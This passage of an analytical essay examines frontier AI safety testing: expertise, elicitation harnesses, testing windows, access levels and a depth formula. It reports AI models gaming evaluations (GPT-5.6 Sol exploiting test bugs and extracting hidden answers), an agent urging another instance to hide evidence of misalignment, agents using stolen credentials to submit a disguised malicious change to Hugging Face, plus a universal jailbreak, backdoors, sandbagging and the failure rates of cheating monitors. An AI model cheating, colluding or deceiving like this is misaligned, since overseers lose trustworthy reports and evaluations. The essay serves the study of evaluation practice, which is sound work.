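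The supply of specialists can grow, but slowly. SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, adding to its expertise in virology, machine learning, software and policy. But Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* stated in 2023 that work in these fields takes a lot of time and expertise. A short testing window makes the shortage worse because the right specialist may not be available during it.

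Experts' judgements are also partly subjective, and agreement rates can make them look more consistent than they are. If two experts each flag 20% of answers as unsafe at random, they will still agree 68% of the time, mostly on which answers are safe. An agreement rate of 80% would therefore be only modest evidence of a shared standard. Companies could ask several experts to grade the same answers independently, then publish the agreement rate and the reasons for disagreements.

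A more basic objection is that experts may no longer be the best judges of models' answers if, as the VCT scores suggest, models answer practical virology questions better than virologists do. An automated benchmark already does much of an expert's work on questions with settled answers. But a high score doesn't show that a model can choose the right question or recognise its own mistakes. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the test, yet it defended its misreading of a paper.

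The objection gets stronger as models exceed what any expert knows. An expert who has never seen a method may have to try it in a laboratory to tell whether it works, which could be slow, dangerous or illegal. The value of r in the formula above would then fall even for the best specialists. Mueller and Donoughe say help that exceeds expert ability is the hardest case to measure.

Automation is also taking over some of the generalist's work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks, alongside human experts and outside testers. Automated searches can try far more prompts than people can, but someone still has to decide which harms to look for and whether the model's answers would work.

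### Testers with classified knowledge

Governments can partly relieve the shortage of expertise. The Frontier Model Forum says outside testing may be particularly useful in classified fields, where companies may lack the necessary data or expertise. A tester with a security clearance might know things an academic virologist might not, such as which technical obstacles stopped an earlier weapons programme, and could then test whether a model helps overcome them.

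Government institutes also employ people who can do the technical work. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, describes a group of scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity. UK AISI has specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail. OpenAI lists separate biological evaluations of GPT-5.5 by CAISI and SecureBio. Separate evaluations are less likely to miss a danger for the same reason.

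Secrecy limits how much others can learn from such tests. A government may be unable to explain a finding to company staff who lack clearances, leaving them to fix a problem they don't fully understand. Outside scientists can't check the reasoning. Requiring clearances also shrinks an already small pool of experts. Classified knowledge can help testers ask better questions and recognise dangerous answers, but it doesn't help them get a full answer out of the model.

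## Skill at eliciting what a model can do

Getting a full answer out of a model takes different expertise from knowing which answers are dangerous. Suppose an AI agent gives up halfway through planning an experiment. A virologist can say what the plan lacks. An engineer who has worked with many agents may notice that the test software cut off half of the instructions, and can fix this without knowing virology. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also mentions research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

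### The choices a tester makes

The prompt has to explain the task, the rules and the tools, and small additions can matter. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give the example of an agent that submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of its token budget left. Telling the agent how much budget remains and reminding it to check may be enough to fix this. The tools limit which steps the agent can take, so a model that could break into a server will fail if it has no command line.

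The harness controls what happens between steps. The simplest common design, ReAct, lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a more elaborate design called Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action. The harness also manages the model's memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to either drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary (called compaction).

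Testers also decide how many attempts to allow. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, then:

**chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and 50 attempts give 92%. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker finds out quickly whether an exploit works and can try again, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not discover a mistake for weeks. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends allowing many attempts where that fits the threat, as it does in coding.

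The computing budget limits how long each attempt can last. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the compute an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled human would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the institute's simulated company networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. On the institute's narrower hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete four times in five) of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

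### Reading transcripts for spurious failures

METR's guidelines sort an agent's failures by how easily a tester could fix them:

| Failure | Example | What METR recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness accidentally cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then let any failures in the final test stand |
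| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it during the final test, or fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |

A trade-off is hard to fix because a change that helps with one task may hurt another. For example, telling the agent to check less would save its budget on one task but cause careless mistakes on others. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories hold up in practice. The recommendations also leave a lot to the tester's judgment, so METR suggests that a third party review the transcripts. If reruns and exclusions lower the total score, METR treats that as a sign that someone is gaming the evaluation.

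Even experienced testers find such faults in their own software. When METR looked through transcripts in which agents did worse than expected, it found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. A tester who read only the scores would have attributed those failures to the model.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher by using fewer actions. It has produced one of the clearest demonstrations of how much the harness can affect results, though it doesn't test dangerous abilities.

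In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, so they read some of its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to compact long conversations. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

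ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had kept its harness generic on purpose, to make comparisons between companies fair. When it tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used both that harness and a "Provider Adapter" with OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, at costs of about $26,000 and $19,000. Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, so the rows below make a fairer comparison:

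| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting to about 80 at the low setting. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

Skill and access both contributed to the higher score. Someone had to read the attempts and recognise that the model was losing its memory. OpenAI already offered the two settings to ordinary developers, so testers didn't need special access to use them, but they did need to know that the settings mattered. Even a skilled tester couldn't have fixed the problem fully without OpenAI's cooperation, because the adapter carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read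 and only OpenAI can supply.

The adapter's 99.9% is the better score for estimating what users could achieve with a company's product, because the adapter is much closer to real use. A test of dangerous abilities should probably use something like it. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because each model gets the same memory and has to select which notes to keep itself. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

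Tools can also raise a model's score. In another test, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such help. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that boost would be a reason to include the tools, because an attacker would have them too.

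### How much better elicitation gains

Other studies have held the model fixed and varied the elicitation, with mixed results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three harnesses on general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. One harness was plain ReAct, and the other two made the model plan first. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

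The gap for Opus first measured only 14 points, half the corrected figure, because a software fault made many runs with the two planning harnesses fail and those runs were counted as wrong answers. The true effect of the harness could still be smaller than 28 points, because the ReAct version had a different web-browsing tool. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, which a determined user would turn on.

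Researchers at the UK institute tested budgets instead. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same simple harness, with compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer. They then measured how much the models gained beyond the budgets that published tests usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
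|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are not very surprising, since the larger budget was less than twice the usual one. The HealthBench result is more informative, because a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

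Some of these gains would also be hard to achieve in practice. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which raised the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. This happened because the models often couldn't tell which of their answers was best, and an attacker without an answer key would have the same problem.

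Extra engineering doesn't always improve a model's results. METR compared its own general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It resampled its data many times. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%), and with GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The companies built these products for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to respond. The models tested dated from late 2025 at the latest, and newer ones may make better use of the products.

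The gain therefore depends heavily on the model, the task and the starting point, and testers can't know its size in advance. A tester who gets a low score after trying only one harness at one budget can't tell whether a different setup would add as much as it did in the Opus test, 28 points, or as little as it did in the GPT-5.5 test.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Elicitation can also bring out behaviour that testers must interpret. METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 100 coding tasks, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted source code that gave the expected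 answer.

METR scored these runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

How testers score cheating can change the result. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The task is then beyond the model's 50% time horizon, right at it or within it, respectively.

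Each method of scoring runs in which the model cheated relies on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Counting cheats as failures is correct only if the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and a model that finds a shortcut is unlikely to attempt an honest solution. Leaving out those runs assumes that the remaining ones are typical, and it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheats as successes gives a misleading measure of research ability, though it would be more defensible in a test of hacking, where finding a hidden file may be the skill being tested.

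Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour reading is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the 270-hour reading is nearly seven working weeks. METR trusted none of these figures, but it still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under test. The conclusion is plausible, but it depended on METR's judgement of this wider evidence, and another competent tester could have been less confident.

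METR also thinks that its harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. A model before Sol had caused the same difficulty. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

### What OpenAI and the UK institute advise

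Under OpenAI's playbook, evaluators should decide what they want to claim before they choose a harness. To support a claim about the most a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user could plausibly have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for each one. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

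The playbook also recommends reporting the cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. Reporting only the 2% success rate would make the ability look negligible. OpenAI says evaluators should present a result as a lower bound when scores are still rising at the largest budget. Scores were still rising in a UK test of simulated cyberattacks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

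AISI now tests models at several compute budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Under its elicitation protocol, testers run a pilot study, set a baseline, exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, and report failed experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI also varies its elicitation to match attackers with different levels of technical skill and computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only a test configuration without details of how testers elicited that ability.

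OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, because many users will have that interface. But METR's comparison with GPT-5 suggests that a company's own product isn't always the best harness for a test, so evaluators who stop at the baseline could still underestimate the model.

### Do companies know their models best?

A company could reply that outsiders will always lag behind the people who built the model. The ARC-AGI-3 episode supports this. OpenAI's staff knew how they had trained Sol to use its earlier reasoning, and they found in the transcripts what the benchmark's designers had left out. METR also relied on the developer's knowledge when it based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

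But the knowledge was easy to pass on because it consisted of two settings, which ARC Prize could use as soon as it chose to. OpenAI now shares elicitation guidance with outside evaluators. The reply is therefore a much better argument for giving outsiders that guidance than for leaving the tests to the company.

The company's incentives matter too. OpenAI had good reason to look for a fault in the harness, because a low score on a puzzle benchmark is bad publicity. Staff may be less eager to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, since that score can let a release go ahead. METR's guidelines suggest having a second team try to improve substantially on the first team's score, a check that both companies and outsiders can use. If the second team succeeds, the first test was too weak. That team can also fine-tune the model to look for hidden ability.

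### AI agents as testers

The shortage of people with these skills would matter less if AI agents could do the work, and they already do some of it. When the UK institute's red-teamers attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used Codex to build a custom harness that kept a successful jailbreak going across many turns and requests. METR uses a language model to scan its runs for cheating. AISI and NIST have worked with other evaluators on similar tools for reading transcripts.

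The evidence so far suggests that agents can usefully help people review transcripts but are unreliable at judging them on their own. METR has people check the runs that its cheating scanner flags, and NIST describes designing and validating a scanner as a repeated process. Suppose a monitor read 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contained real misconduct, and was as accurate as METR's earlier monitor for sandbagging, which caught 79% of planted cases and wrongly flagged about 14% of transcripts. It would flag about 40 of the 50 and about 130 of the other 950. People would have about 170 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but more than three quarters of the flags would be wrong and about 10 real cases would be missed.

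Agents do worse when they have to decide what to investigate. They neglected useful tools in *AuditBench* and often lost Anthropic's hidden-objective game. Both experiments used models that are no longer the best, so today's agents may do better. But the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026 still had little confidence in their agents' judgement.

A more capable agent is not necessarily a trustworthy tester. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the most capable models of its time and also the one that METR caught cheating most often. A model that takes shortcuts when it is being tested might also take them when it tests another model. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included a model's attempts to tell another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using a different company's model as the tester and planting known faults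 to see whether it reports them.

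## Whether access and expertise matter more than days

Testers who know how to get the most out of a model still need time to try their methods on it. Companies and evaluators have published how long some of their tests lasted.

### The record of testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing windows disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong. OpenAI and SecureBio both confirm the dates for GPT-5.5. The table adds Apollo Research's window for Astra, from that model's system card.

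| Model | Release | Outside tester | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
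| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These figures are calendar time, and the amount of testing done in that time varies. SecureBio's experts spent about 22 hours of their eight days questioning GPT-5.5 by hand. Google's outside testers had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, but some worked on it full-time and others one to three days a week. miclchen points out that a tester who gets access seven days before a launch may not have all seven days for testing.

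Many windows remain unpublished. METR's account of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation describes what OpenAI provided but gives no testing dates.

The recorded testing windows show no single trend in length. METR's windows at OpenAI grew from six days to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, then fell to two weeks. At Anthropic, UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later.

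### The 2025 dispute over shortened testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described fewer resources as well as less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts the shorter testing time with the six months testers had for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless".

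Other evidence partly supports this account. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, although it didn't say how long each had the model. Red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. METR later had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5.

But these groups did different work, so their testing periods aren't directly comparable. The red-teamers tried a wide range of prompts, while METR ran a set of tests for autonomous abilities. METR also got three weeks with GPT-5 a few months after the newspaper's report, so the report is a better guide to early 2025 than to later OpenAI releases.

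When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing and managing dangerous capabilities. That policy is about what to test, so citing it didn't address the complaint about how long testers have.

Automation would be a better defence of short testing periods. Software can ask every new checkpoint the same questions with little human effort, so a company with automated tests might do in days what once took months. This works for existing tests that still challenge the model, but it helps much less when someone has to design a new test or work out what a strange answer means.

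Old tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to reveal their limits. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model had saturated the existing evaluations, and that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing procedures. He was also concerned that Anthropic was automating more of the process. Running a saturated test faster saves time without revealing more about the model's limits.

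### The 20-day standard

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for much of the work on substantially novel systems.

GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose window may have met this standard. The period from METR's first access on 10 July to 6 August, the day before the release, contains exactly 20 weekdays. But METR's work took only three weeks, and it isn't clear whether its access continued until the release. UK AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of the standard.

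Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with three weeks or less can run public benchmarks and basic attacks, which often reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat a test that failed. A longer window allows this work but takes more of the company's staff time and may delay the release.

The model may also change during a long window, so testers could spend 20 days on a version that differs from the one the company releases. This can happen in a short window too. The two GPT-5.5 checkpoints SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. A company could reduce the problem by giving testers an early checkpoint for the slow work, then letting them rerun their automated tests on the final version.

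Charnock and colleagues include at least 20 business days in all three of their proposed access levels. The levels differ mainly in what testers can see and do, so a company that wants better testing under this scheme has to offer more than extra time. Three weeks would still fall short of the 20-day minimum, even with deep access.

### Dangers that more days won't reveal

The case for putting access and expertise ahead of days rests on two premises:

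1. At a given level of access, some dangers stay out of reach however long the testers have.
2. Testers without the right expertise can have evidence of a danger in front of them and fail to recognise it.

If access and expertise both affect the depth of testing, two tests of the same length can differ greatly in depth. The claim that access and expertise matter more than the number of days is stronger, because it also requires comparing how much each adds.

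A backdoor illustrates the premise about access. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a model writes sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains one exact sequence of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A tester who tried a million per second would need about three million years to try them all, so having 20 days instead of 5 would make no practical difference.

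Charnock and colleagues say that white-box access makes backdoors easier to find, and that black-box testers would struggle even with the full training data. They may be too pessimistic about the data, since the winning teams in Anthropic's hidden-objective game found the objective there. But training data is also a form of access, and giving testers more days doesn't provide it.

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 gives a less extreme example. One of its tests, ABLE, measures whether an AI agent can use specialised biological software to complete a protein-design project with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times with the main GPT-5.5 checkpoint, compared with 10 for other models. The checkpoint still refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few remaining runs.

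For the same launch, OpenAI gave CAISI a checkpoint with reduced refusals. CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and found no sign of a broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security. SecureBio could hardly have made that comparison with a model that kept refusing. In its cyber tests, CAISI could switch to the reduced-refusal checkpoint whenever the launch version declined a request, so its specialists did not have to search for a prompt that worked.

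This comparison shows how switching checkpoints can remove an obstacle that remains after repeated runs. It isn't a controlled comparison, because the two organisations used different tests and experts, and CAISI's testing window isn't public.

Critics of the premise can reply that "out of reach" is too strong, because skilled testers often find a way around limited access. UK AISI's red-teamers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. In *AuditBench*, the tools that worked best didn't use the model's internals.

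This reply works well for refusals, which a clever prompt may overcome, but badly for a danger that never shows up in the output, such as sandbagging by a model that always hides its reasons. The jailbreak is also weak evidence for longer testing periods, because the red-teamers needed only six hours and their skill mattered far more than the number of days.

Time can still help testers get better access. After UK AISI reported its jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the version it then supplied had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. A few more days might have been enough for OpenAI to supply a corrected version. The claim that access and expertise matter more than days is therefore most convincing when the company has settled the terms of access in advance and won't change them.

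### Dangers the wrong testers overlook

An analyst can have the evidence and still miss its meaning, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. One of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code project, with a description that made the change look harmless. METR's team asked another AI agent to read the transcript and write up what had happened, but its account didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

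A second AI reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR's human researchers recognised it as a straightforward deception. The AI reviewers had the relevant transcript, so lack of access doesn't explain the error. More time with the transcript probably wouldn't have helped either, since METR found that these reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying.

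One argument for longer testing windows is that they give testers time to gain expertise. A team with a month can read the literature, consult a virologist or hire someone. The same investigation supports this argument. METR's team first thought the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage in a project. They learned only during their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that was directing the work of many others. The same people understood the evidence better after more time with it and more conversations with OpenAI's staff.

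That kind of gap is fairly easy to close, because someone nearby knows the answer. A lack of laboratory experience is much harder to make up for, and no testing window would be long enough for testers to gain what SecureBio's experts brought to testing GPT-5.5. A team also has to know that it needs help. Testers who mistake a dangerous answer for a harmless one have no reason to call a specialist, however long they have.

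Some specialists may only be available if the testers have enough notice, especially when the work requires a security clearance. For tests that need these specialists, a longer window could improve the team's expertise, but early notice would do the same without lengthening the window.

### Equal windows, unequal tests

METR has twice had six days for its work. The two periods would look equal in a table of testing windows, but the work was very different. In September 2024, METR tested whether o1-preview could act autonomously and do AI research. In the summer of 2026, it spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts from the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, including their raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

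The example shows that the number of days doesn't fully measure a test's depth, but it doesn't show that access matters more. Two tests with the same access can also differ in depth if only one team has time to repeat its experiments. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, the testers had the access they needed to catch Oak but ran out of time to use it.

Good access doesn't guarantee a useful measurement either. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model, which apparently had fewer safeguards, but METR still couldn't get a robust time horizon estimate because the model cheated. More days with the same tasks would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR would have needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and designing those takes time, though much of that work could happen before the testing window opens.

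Charnock and colleagues write that testers usually need more time to make use of deeper access. A large set of internal documents, for example, is less useful to testers who have no time to read it. They add that some access saves time, because log-probabilities reduce the sampling work and richer information about the model can help testers interpret their results more quickly.

They conclude that the different kinds of access don't seem to be substitutes for one another, even though a company can partly make up for a short testing period with deeper access. Access to log-probabilities, for example, may save a tester several days of sampling, but the tester still needs time to design new experiments.

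### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

The best counterexample to the claim is Apollo Research's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", so it decided not to provide a formal assessment at that stage.

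Apollo had the right expertise and access to the model, but its lack of time to develop new experiments was enough to prevent an assessment. At most eight weekdays separated the first checkpoint from the release, and Apollo has indicated that its actual window was shorter.

Supporters of deeper access could answer that better tools would have shortened the work. For example, the steering that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview might have helped Apollo tell whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. But Apollo would still have had to learn the tool, run controls and interpret the results. A company can shorten this work by supplying ready-made tools, though outsiders then depend more on the company's methods.

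The other testers of Opus 4.6 also had short windows. UK AISI had three working days, and CAISI had a week. A short window is probably much less of a problem for testers who can run existing tasks than for those who have to invent new ones. Testers may need new tests more often as models saturate the old ones, which would make time more important than it was when benchmarks lasted for several generations of models.

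Apollo took a different approach to Astra, publishing the results of its three days of testing with a warning that they proved little. Both decisions protected readers from false reassurance, but readers still lacked the deep assessment that a longer window might have allowed. In the formula for a clean result, d is zero if the test doesn't happen.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation tested what experienced outsiders could learn in very little time with unusually deep access. Because it followed an incident, METR and Redwood Research had the advantage of knowing there was misbehaviour to explain, whereas pre-release testers have to find out whether there is any.

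OpenAI planned a two-day visit by the three researchers at the end of July, then invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set of 1,196. METR says the team understood substantially more with each return visit and that the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

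The improvement is evidence that both time and access matter, because OpenAI provided more of both. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the researchers' AI agents could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Higher limits are a form of access that lets testers do more each day. A job that took ten hours at the first limit could in principle take one hour at the last.

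Even so, the researchers couldn't read most of the material themselves. METR says the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have 180 hours. If the visit had been twice as long, they could still have read less than 1% of the text.

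They therefore relied on AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, later described the agents' output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

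METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. It also says the team could not have done a similar investigation in six days without the agents. More time would have let the researchers check more of the agents' claims, even if they could never have read everything. The six-day limit therefore almost certainly made the findings less reliable.

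Other limits were unrelated to the number of days. OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that later period for the analysis. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The researchers also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

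With a month on the premises under the same terms, the investigators would have produced a more careful account of the same week. They needed a broader agreement to study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

### A model with a ceiling

A simple formula combines the two sides of the argument:

**d = a × (1 − e^(−t/T))**

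As before, d is the depth of the test. The ceiling, a, is the greatest depth the testers could reach with their access and expertise, given unlimited time. t is the number of days available, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. T is the set-up time, which is longer when the tools are harder to build or learn. The testers reach about 63% of their ceiling after T days and about 95% after 3T days.

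Suppose one team can only send prompts to the finished product. Its ceiling is 0.4 and its set-up time is 5 days. Another team has a helpful-only model, access to internals and the right experts, which gives it a ceiling of 0.9. It needs 10 days to set up because it has more to learn. The last column shows the same deep access with a set-up time of 20 days:

| Days available | Shallow access (a = 0.4, T = 5) | Deep access (a = 0.9, T = 10) | Deep access, slow set-up (a = 0.9, T = 20) |
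|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

All of these numbers are invented. Twenty days of shallow access give a depth of 0.39, only slightly more than the 0.35 that the team with deep access reaches in 5 days. If the chance of danger was 20% before testing, a clean result would lower it to about 13% after 20 days of shallow access, about 14% after 5 days of deep access, and about 5% after 20 days of deep access.

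The team with shallow access gains almost nothing after day 20 because it is already close to its ceiling, and even a year of testing would not take it above 0.4. In this situation, access and expertise clearly matter more than days.

For a team that starts with shallow access and only 5 days, however, extra days help slightly more than deep access. Adding 15 days raises depth by 0.14, while providing deep access raises it by 0.10. Doing both raises depth by 0.53, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Whether access or days matter more therefore depends on what the testers already have.

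Deep access can make a short test worse. When set-up takes 20 days, the team with deep access does worse than the team with shallow access until about day 10. A sensible team would avoid this loss by using simple prompts first and the harder tools later. But a team that spent a three-day test trying to get an unfamiliar tool to work could learn less than it would have from ordinary questions.

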